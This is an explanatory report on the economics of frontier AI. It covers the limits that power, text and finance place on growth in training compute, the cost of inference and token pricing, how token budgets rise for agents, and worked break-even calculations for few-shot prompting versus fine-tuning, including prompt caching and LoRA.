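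### Electricity

The power needed for training runs grows more slowly than their compute, because newer chips do more work per watt and longer runs spread the work over more time. Even so, only the largest power plants can generate 10 gigawatts. The largest known AI data centre in mid-2026, which Amazon built in Indiana for Anthropic, had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

The main difficulty is getting enough power to a particular place quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares AI's total power use to that of New York state, and *AI in 2030* projects that AI will use only 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of the world's electricity that year. But a data centre needs a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment, and sites with all of these ready are scarce. Anthropic is therefore spreading one 1.4-gigawatt expansion over five sites, with several developers working in parallel.

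Developers can also get around limits on grid power by building gas generators on site, or solar panels with batteries, or by splitting a training run between data centres, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches that level, a 10-gigawatt training run would be possible in principle, but would use most of the company's capacity.

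Electricity therefore seems more likely to delay particular sites than to end the growth. But the growth is expensive. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so ten gigawatts would cost $380 billion, nearly twice the cost that *AI in 2030* projected for the largest cluster.

### Text

*AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public text written by people at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. A run of 10²⁹ operations would then train a model of 29 trillion parameters on about 580 trillion tokens, which might use up all the public text there is.

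Developers that train smaller models on more text will exhaust the stock of text sooner. By 2025, Qwen3-1.7B had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. If training sets grew 2.7-fold a year from that size, they would pass the low estimate of the stock in about a year and the high estimate in a little over three years.

This doesn't have to stop compute from growing. Counting images, audio and video might increase the stock tenfold or more, although it's unclear how much they would improve a model's other abilities. Models can also write their own training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have used only tens of millions of tokens of problems and solutions from people for its reasoning model R1, which then generated trillions of tokens of attempts from them. This method works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and nobody knows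 how well it will extend to others.

A shortage of text would also matter less if the best models stay small. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 18 trillion tokens under the same rule.

### Who pays?

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres with the cash from their existing businesses. Epoch AI fitted trends to their accounts from 2023 to early 2026 and found that their operating cash flow was growing by 23 per cent a year and their capital spending by 70 per cent. On those trends, capital spending overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle passed that point first and Amazon was reaching it in mid-2026, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30 per cent (The Next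 Web, 2026).

If both trends continued for a year after capital spending reached the level of cash flow, spending would be 1.38 times cash flow, and the companies would have to fund 28 per cent of their spending from other sources. After another year, that share would be 48 per cent.

The hyperscalers have begun to borrow. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, and the Bank expects the industry's financing needs to rise again in 2027.

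The best evidence that lenders will keep paying is a case study, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August, investors had committed nearly the whole amount in loans. In the largest deal, they agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders asked for 5.75 per cent interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. (The gap overstates what the guarantee is worth, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first.)

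Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Lenders accepted some of Anthropic's risk directly and arranged much of the money before its revenue rose sharply. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by the end of 2028.

The same deal illustrates a concern in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, which called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom would lose a major customer and have to cover Anthropic's debts at the same time. Broadcom would also be trying to lease or sell the used chips when demand was probably weak. Supplier guarantees make it easier to raise money when confidence is high, but they make a loss of confidence more damaging.

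Demand for compute is currently strong. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet it. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, more slowly than earlier in the year, but at that rate it would still more than quadruple in a year. Investors are much less sure about later earnings. In one week in November, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, some of which they later regained.

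### From 2027 to 2030

The forecasts for these years imply quite different amounts of compute. The last column below applies the re-fitted DeepMind formula for loss:

| Path | Growth in compute, end of 2027 to end of 2030 | Fall in the part of the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps growing fivefold a year | 125 times | 58% |
| Growth slows to that of the chip supply, 2.5-fold a year | 16 times | 39% |
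| Yearly spending on data centres stops growing after 2027 | 5 times | 26% |

*AI in 2030* predicts growth close to the fivefold path. In more recent work on chip shares, Epoch AI expects that, within a few years, the leading developers will slow down, come to dominate the industry, or both. Financial analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' capital spending at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

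Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because chips would improve and each year's purchases would add to those already installed. If nobody retired any chips, the world's stock would grow 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.7-fold in 2029 and 1.6-fold in 2030. The Bank of England warns that these commitments could come under strain if people came to expect less revenue from AI, though it doesn't predict a date for a fall in spending. A crash would be worse than flat spending, but developers would still have their installed chips and could keep improving their methods.

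The analysts' forecast of flat spending is weak evidence that growth will stop. Their consensus estimate for AI spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January of that year to $730 billion by July. Since they missed a change that large over six months, they probably can't predict spending in 2029.

But even the 2.5-fold path needs spending to keep growing 70 per cent a year, from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $5.4 trillion in 2030, or about 5 per cent of what the world economy produces today. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic triples every year from the $100 billion that Todd counted in July 2026, it will reach $8.1 trillion by July 2030 and could pay for that. If it only doubles each year, it will reach $1.6 trillion, which could pay for the flat path but not the faster ones. Growth between the two slower paths therefore seems most likely.

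## Is it getting cheaper or dearer to run the largest models?

Revenue from people using the models has to pay for all these chips, and companies usually charge by the token. In 2020, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models of late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An output token from one of the best models is therefore only a third cheaper than it was six years ago.

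By some estimates, the price of an answer of a given quality falls more than tenfold every year, but a single difficult task can now cost hundreds of dollars. Both can be true because the cost of a task depends on the number of tokens it uses as well as the price per token.

### What goes into the price of a token

Imagine a company that runs a model with 50 billion parameters, all of them active, on one H100 chip that rents for $2 an hour. By the rule of 2, each token takes 10¹¹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chip can do the arithmetic for 4,000 tokens a second:

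- 4,000 × 3,600 = 14.4 million tokens an hour
- $2 / 14.4 million ≈ 14 cents per million tokens

But the chip can't work that fast for a single customer, because it has to fetch the parameters from its memory for every new token. At one byte each, the parameters take up 50 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so fetching them takes about 15 milliseconds. That customer would get 67 tokens a second, at about $8.30 per million, while most of the chip's arithmetic units sat idle.

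Batching solves this problem. Once the chip has fetched some parameters, it can apply them to one token for each of 60 customers before fetching more. Serving 60 customers at 67 tokens a second each produces about 4,000 tokens a second, which brings the cost back down to 14 cents.

Batching has limits because the chip also stores intermediate results for every conversation, known as the KV cache, and has to read each conversation's cache separately. Longer conversations need larger caches, which leaves room for fewer customers on each chip. In mixture-of-experts models, different customers' tokens also need different sub-networks, so the chips have to hold all the sub-networks and read most of them.

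This is also why output costs more than input. The model has the whole input from the start, so it can process thousands of input tokens each time it fetches the parameters. But it has to write output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Fable 5.2's output costs five times as much as its input. Output from DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs three times as much as input, at $3.96 versus $1.32 at peak times in September 2026, according to *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026).

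Customers can also pay twice the price for Fable 5.2's fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Anthropic doesn't explain how it works, but smaller batches would have this effect, since each customer would wait less and fewer customers would share the cost.

Epoch AI now judges a chip's usefulness for inference by its memory and how quickly it communicates with other chips, as well as by its number of operations, because operations alone are a poor guide. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's findings.

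The rest of the price is profit and overheads. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's relatively high margin means its chips offer less performance per dollar than some custom chips that other companies design. The model's owner adds its own margin, which outsiders can't easily estimate. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have 450 billion active parameters, and a model of that size would cost about $1.25 per million output tokens to run under the ideal conditions above. Fable's price is 32 times that, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how large Fable is, and its price also has to help pay for idle chips, research and training.

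### The same quality gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly prices have fallen. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75 per cent for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less.

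This is equivalent to about an 80-fold fall each year, much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The price of a task that models have done well for years is therefore unlikely to fall 13-fold in the next year.

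Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached a lower figure by a different method. They took archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a test. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

- log(cost of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The coefficient c measures how quickly the cost changes for models with the same score. The score enters the equation as log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The analysis excludes any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a sensible customer would not choose it.

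For GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. For a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold a year. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on 13 data points and its confidence interval includes the possibility of no fall. As Epoch AI also found, the cost fell faster at higher levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the best scores and 1.7-fold for the worst.

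They also tried to separate the causes. Competition between hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model near the cost of running it. The cost of a given score from open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold fall each year to better algorithms, including distillation (training small models to imitate the answers of large ones) and compression of the KV cache.

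Estimates based on the price per token are lower still. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices and adjusted them for the models' capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59. The prices of models already on sale fell only 7 per cent a year. Companies mostly cut prices by releasing a better model at a similar price. Half of the fall in the adjusted price came in two months when several new models appeared. The adjusted price didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

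*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does a similar calculation but gives more weight to the models that people use most. It finds a fall of 71 per cent a year. Here are the four estimates on the same scale:

| Source | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test at a given score, for competitive models | about 5- to 10-fold |
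| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Price per token at a given capability, weighted by use | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token at a given capability, unweighted | 1.7-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they describe different customers. Epoch AI's figure applies to a customer with a fixed task who will switch to whichever model does it most cheaply. The bottom two estimates come closer to covering the whole range of models on sale, and they miss any savings from models that use fewer tokens to reach the same answer. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because even when Zhu tracked only the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, it fell by 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on the level.

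Distilled models also tend to do better on tests than in real work, which would exaggerate the falls at the top of the table. Investors may also be funding some of the decline. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been making large losses, so they may be selling below cost.

Whatever the true rate, customers have spent most of the savings on better models. The average price they paid per token fell only 17 per cent a year, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, far less than the price of a fixed level of capability.

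### The best result can get dearer

Gundlach and colleagues also calculated that the cost of running the best-scoring model available at each date rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of achieving a given score fell. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much.

The extra inference comes mainly from larger models and longer reasoning. Roughly half of the improvement in GPQA Diamond scores was associated with higher spending per run. The link was much weaker for the mathematics problems, where cheap models improved almost as quickly as expensive ones.

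Recent tests show that costs can rise steeply as scores approach the top. *Razavi-Bench* (2026) has models answer 150 questions about analogue circuits. A score of about 88 per cent costs under $3 for the whole set, and 95 per cent costs about $8. The last 3.5 points cost another $20, or nearly $6 a point. Models can reliably answer almost two-thirds of the questions for about a cent each, so the harder questions account for almost all of the cost.

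In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 on one group of tasks and cost $32.98 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 and cost $4.59 per task. Astra cost about seven times as much for a score 4.5 per cent higher.

Reasoning is only sometimes worth its price. Providers bill it as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, even if the customer never reads them. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tested models on finding and comparing texts, and reports that reasoning made up 28 to 81 per cent of the cost of running the reasoning models. The researchers turned reasoning down or off in six models, and four of them did as well or better at searching. In contrast, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested models on controlling robots, and reports that more reasoning raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 14.6 percentage points for about 90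 cents more per attempt.

### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent works in steps. It might open a file, read the result, run a program and read the error message. At every step the software sends the model the whole history so far, so the customer pays for the early steps again and again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a task with 50 steps takes this much input:

- 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,000 × (50 × 51) / 2 ≈ 1.3 million tokens

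The history itself is only 50,000 tokens long. Doubling the task to 100 steps would quadruple the total input to 5 million tokens.

In *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), a test in which models have to explore their surroundings to complete a task, Claude Opus 5.5 read an average of 1.35 million tokens per task and wrote only 6,600. Gemini 3.8 Flash read 4.4 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, so a customer couldn't tell from a price list alone which was cheaper to use.

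The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied what happens when agents are allowed to use far more tokens than usual. The computation a model uses while working on a task is called test-time compute. An agent can use it for one long attempt, in which it notices and fixes its mistakes, or for several shorter attempts.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. Agents could solve about 8 per cent of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only with a limit of at least 10 million tokens. More tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running a program. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

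AISI also has a longer cybersecurity exercise called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the exercise on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. At Fable 5.2's list price, that budget would cost:

- 30 × $8 = $240 if every token were input
- 30 × $40 = $1,200 if every token were output

An agent with the same ratio of input to output tokens as Opus 5.5 in EmbodiedExploreGym would cost about $245 to run, or $12 for each hour of the expert's time. The same number of tokens would cost about $40 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices, though V4 Pro might not be able to finish the exercise.

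Across many cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. But its example figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week rise much more steeply than that. Scaling up proportionally from The Last Ones would give 60 million tokens for a 40-hour week, which would cost about $490 at Fable's prices. A billion tokens would cost over $8,000. AISI's results so far don't settle which estimate is closer, and the difference matters to anyone planning to hand long projects to agents.

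### Will the burden last?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggests that the cost of using AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. Ord says that almost nobody asks about this cost, although charts of the growing task lengths are widely known. He estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 for each hour of human work it replaced on 45-minute tasks, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

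Ord holds that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so customers benefit only if they pay for the extra tokens. Ord compared the effects of inference and reinforcement learning using two charts of competition mathematics scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundred times more computation for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. Since the second gain was roughly half as large, matching the first would take another hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much in total.

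This matters because developers pay for training once:

- cost per task = training cost / number of tasks + inference cost per task

If a training run costs $100 million and the model does a billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each. With ten billion tasks, it adds only a cent. But if each task needs $10 of inference, that cost stays the same however many customers there are. Ord concludes that progress which relies on inference will be a lasting expense and will spread less evenly. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the era in which everyone could use the same product was over, since OpenAI was introducing a subscription that cost ten times as much.

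However, Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that companies may use much of the extra inference inside their own labs to train the next model. Its cost would then be shared among all of that model's users, like any other training cost.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that customers must pay for the longer outputs, but argues that the expense is temporary. It notes that Ord looked only at models that were the best in the world when they came out, and that later models do the same work for less. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, the fastest rate Epoch AI considers,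 a task that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes, Ord could read only a few points from them, and better training methods may since have made reinforcement learning much more productive. This objection seems right, but Ord's worry about cost stands whatever the exact figure, as long as the best results keep taking a lot of inference.

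AISI's data give some support to both sides. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models could do doubled every 4.7 months, or grew almost sixfold in a year, which supports Epoch AI's side. But raising the budget twentyfold, to 50 million tokens, increased the length of those tasks only about sevenfold, from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. If nearly all the tokens were input at Fable's price, the cost per hour of human work would rise from about $10 to $29, which is the pattern Ord describes.

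So Epoch AI makes a good case that any particular ability will get cheaper, but a weaker case that the newest abilities won't be expensive. Someone who can wait a year will probably pay much less, while someone who always needs the best model faces a new high price each time a better one comes out. The fall in price for a particular ability is also less certain for whole tasks than for test questions. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, although the data covered few of the cheapest models and were too limited to test Epoch AI's estimate.

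### One task in 2020 and in 2026

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* records list prices for input ranging from 1 cent per million tokens to $150, the price of OpenAI's o1-pro. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents, 1/600 of GPT-3's price, and did better on most tests than GPT-4, which had cost $30. Prices for the leading models have fallen much less. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the previous version of Fable cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and that output price is only slightly lower than GPT-3's.

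To see what this means in practice, take a report of 1,500 tokens that someone wants summarised in 300. GPT-3 charged the same for input and output, so the summary cost 1,800 × $60 / 1,000,000, or 10.8 cents. The table compares this with late 2026, assuming that every model cuts the text into the same number of tokens:

| Model and method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,500 | 300 | 10.8 cents |
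| Fable 5.2, answering directly | 1,500 | 300 | 2.4 cents |
| Fable 5.2, after 2,100 tokens of reasoning | 1,500 | 2,400 | 10.8 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the same reasoning | 1,500 | 2,400 | 1.1 cents |
| Fable 5.2 as an agent, taking 50 steps | 1,275,000 | 6,500 | $10.46 |

If Fable answers directly, the summary costs less than a quarter of what it did in 2020. If it first reasons for about 2,100 tokens, or some 1,500 words, the whole saving is lost. DeepSeek's model could reason for just as long and still cost about a tenth as much as GPT-3.

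In the last row, the customer also wants the agent to check the report's claims against the company's files. GPT-3 could not have done this, since its context window held only 2,048 tokens. The task costs almost a hundred times as much as the original summary, and almost all of the bill is for rereading the same history. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) gives a price of only 20 cents per million tokens for input the model has already stored, which could bring the cost down to about a dollar.

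## What does it cost to adapt a model by prompting, and by fine-tuning?

A customer who uses few-shot prompting pays for the same worked examples with every query. Fine-tuning removes the examples from the prompt, but the customer pays for the training and often pays more per token afterwards. Which is cheaper depends mostly on how many queries the customer will send.

### The break-even point

Let T be the training bill, P the price of a query that includes the examples, and F the price of the same query to a fine-tuned model without them. After n queries:

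- cost of prompting = n × P
- cost of fine-tuning = T + n × F
- the two costs are equal when n = T / (P − F)

P − F is the saving per query from fine-tuning. If it is zero or negative, fine-tuning never saves the customer money, however many queries they send.

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, makes a good example because customers could use it either way. The prices below, per million tokens, come from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* and its current price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*:

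| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | none | $25 |
| Input | $2 | $3 |
| Cached input | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Output | $8 | $12 |

Suppose an online shop wants GPT-4.1 to draft replies to customers' emails. An email has 200 tokens and a reply has 100. The shop could include six or seven old emails with their replies in each prompt, which would add about 2,000 tokens. Or it could fine-tune the model on about 3,300 old emails with their replies, which come to about a million tokens. Training usually goes through the examples several times, and OpenAI charges for each pass, so the shop would pay for 3 million tokens if training took three passes.

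- training: 3 million × $25 per million = $75
- query with examples: 2,200 × $2 per million + 100 × $8 per million = 0.52 cents
- query to the fine-tuned model: 200 × $3 per million + 100 × $12 per million = 0.18 cents
- break-even: $75 / 0.34 cents ≈ 22,000 queries

The result is sensitive to reply length, because output tokens cost $4 more per million with the fine-tuned model. If the replies were longer than 950 tokens, this surcharge would exceed what the shop saved by leaving out the examples, and fine-tuning would always cost more than prompting.

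### What prompt caching changes

The calculation so far assumes that the model processes the examples from scratch each time, but it doesn't have to. A model processes text from left to right, so the intermediate results it computes for the examples don't depend on the email that follows. With prompt caching, the model's owner stores these results and reuses them for the next query that begins with the same text.

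*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (October 2026) measures how much arithmetic caching saves when an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters answers school mathematics questions. With eight worked examples in the prompt, each query took 29,350 billion operations. Caching the examples cut this to 3,340 billion, only 5 per cent more than with no examples. The stored results still take up memory. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, calculated that 32 long examples would need over 144 gigabytes for GPT-3, more than one H100 chip can hold.

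When OpenAI introduced caching in 2024, it charged half price for cached tokens, according to OpenAI's *API Prompt Caching*. For GPT-4.1 it charges a quarter of the normal price. The shop's query with examples then costs 0.22 cents, which leaves a saving of 0.04 cents for fine-tuning:

- $75 / 0.04 cents = 187,500 queries

For a shop with 50,000 emails to answer, prompting would cost $110 with caching and $260 without it. Fine-tuning would cost $165, so it would be cheaper than prompting only if the shop didn't use caching.

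With GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, fine-tuning saves nothing. OpenAI charges $0.40 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $1.60 for output, and doubles the input and output prices for a fine-tuned version. A query costs 0.044 cents with cached examples and 0.048 cents with the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning would cost the shop more per query even if the training were free.

OpenAI's newer models make caching cheaper still. Storing the examples costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing them costs a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price. The stored copy lasts at least 30 minutes after its last use. The beginning of the prompt must match exactly, so the shop has to put the same examples before the email each time. It therefore loses much of the benefit of choosing the most similar examples for each query.

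That suits a researcher who sends thousands of queries in one afternoon. Someone who sends one query an hour might have to pay the storage price every time, and would do better without the cache. They could instead pay 2.5 times the input price to store the examples for 12 hours. Since each reuse costs a tenth of the input price, 12 hourly queries would then cost as much as processing the examples 3.6 times without the cache.

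A customer can sometimes save money by writing a longer prompt, because OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. OpenAI calculates that a customer with 221 tokens of examples and ten queries would pay less by adding enough useful material to reach that minimum. Caching also generally saves more on longer prompts. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching on agents and found savings of 10 to 45 per cent with instructions of 500 tokens and 54 to 89 per cent with 50,000.

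At these prices, the examples add little to the cost of a query. GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, costs 10 cents per million cached tokens, so 2,000 tokens of examples add 0.02 cents. Even if OpenAI offered to fine-tune it for the same $75 and charged nothing extra for using the fine-tuned model, the shop would need 375,000 queries to break even.

### GPT-3's prices in 2021

Fine-tuning used to pay off much sooner. In 2021, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens, for input and output alike, and OpenAI had no caching discount. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release* announced that the company would charge for using fine-tuned models but not for training them. It offered three smaller versions of GPT-3 to everyone and the full-size version, Davinci, to selected applicants. OpenAI mentioned shorter prompts as a way to save money. Because training was free, a customer saved money from the first query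 if fine-tuning made queries any cheaper.

From 8 December 2021, OpenAI charged half the normal token price for training, or $30 per million tokens for Davinci, so the shop's training bill would have been $90. Its prompt, with 2,000 tokens of examples, would have slightly exceeded GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. With 1,700 tokens of examples, a query would have cost 12 cents. The price of using a fine-tuned Davinci at that time is less certain, but a later post on OpenAI's forum, *How is a finetuned model charged for it's usage?*, gives $120 per million tokens. At that rate, a query to the fine-tuned model would have cost 3.6 cents, and the shop would have broken even after about 1,100 queries. If OpenAI charged the same for the fine-tuned model as for the base model, the shop would have broken even after about 900.

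A bill of $90 is not extreme, even for an academic, although Gruetzemacher and Paradice had expected fine-tuning on GPT-3 to have "extreme" prices. The surcharge on later use was the more serious expense, and it grew when OpenAI cut the base model's price to $20 per million tokens (OpenAI, *Language models*). The forum post compares this price with the $120 for a fine-tuned model. A query with examples now cost 4 cents, only 0.4 cents more than one to the fine-tuned model. If training still cost $30 per million tokens, the break-even point had risen about twentyfold, to 22,500 queries.

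OpenAI later reduced the surcharge. Fine-tuned GPT-4o cost 1.5 times as much as its base model, and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini cost twice as much as its own. Training also became cheaper. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, three passes over a training file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40.

Microsoft sold the same models through Azure but charged for them differently. Its *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing* lists the same price per token for fine-tuned and base versions, along with a charge of $84 for each hour of training on Davinci and an hourly fee to keep a fine-tuned model available.

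### How LoRA lowers the cost

An H100 running at the speed assumed earlier could do the arithmetic for fine-tuning all of GPT-3's parameters on the shop's 3 million tokens in 2.2 hours, which would cost less than $5 at $2 an hour.

Memory is the harder problem. While the training program adjusts the parameters, it also has to store other numbers for each one, such as running averages of earlier adjustments. For GPT-3 this takes 1.2 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 15 H100s. Each customer's finished model then needs its own 350 gigabytes of storage.

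Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to avoid most of this. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. A model's parameters are arranged in large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with:

- W + B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product is the same size as W, but together they contain far fewer numbers. In GPT-3, W might be 12,288 by 12,288, which is 151 million numbers. If B is 12,288 by 4 and A is 4 by 12,288, they have 98,304 numbers between them. The method assumes that a new task needs only a fairly simple change to the model, which the product of two thin matrices can represent.

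Hu and colleagues at Microsoft added such pairs to two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers. This makes about 19 million trainable parameters, roughly one for every 10,000 in the model. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training took about a quarter less time. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning, because the program no longer works out how to change every original parameter. This lowers the multiplier in the rule of 6 to roughly 4.

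LoRA saves the most when many customers use the same model. The added parameters for one task take up only 35 megabytes, so 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 need 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Customers can also share chips, because a chip can apply the common parameters to everybody's tokens together and then add each customer's small correction. A customer with a private copy of the whole model can't share a batch with anyone else, which can make a token 60 times as expensive, as in the earlier example of a chip serving one person at a time. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reports that Thinking Machines also uses LoRA to share chips between customers' training runs.

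The original paper's figures are close to a best case. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works better when it also covers the parts of the network that Hu and colleagues left out. On small to medium datasets it then learned as well as full fine-tuning, but it fell behind when there was more to learn than the added parameters could hold. Adding more parameters solves this, but in one of Thinking Machines' tests the additions came to 0.7 billion parameters for a model of 8 billion. Even so, LoRA has made fine-tuning possible for individuals. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), people can now fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

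### Open-weight models in 2026

Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a service that fine-tunes open-weight models with LoRA. Its *Models & Pricing* lists a single set of prices for running each model, with no surcharge for an adapted version. Each query therefore saves the price of the examples left out of the prompt, and enough queries will always recover the cost of training. One of the models, Inkling 2 Small, costs $1.50 per million tokens for training, $0.30 for input and $0.03 for cached input. Training would cost the shop $4.50, and leaving out 2,000 tokens of examples would save 0.06 cents a query, or 0.006 cents if they were cached.

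This table puts the shop's break-even points side by side:

| Model | Training bill | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, December 2021 | $90 | about 1,100 | not available |
| GPT-3, after the price cut | $90 | 22,500 | not available |
| GPT-4.1 | $75 | 22,000 | 187,500 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $15 | 27,000 | never |
| Qwen3-8B on Tinker | $1.32 | 3,400 | 17,000 |
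| Inkling 2 Small on Tinker | $4.50 | 7,500 | 75,000 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Tinker | $96 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

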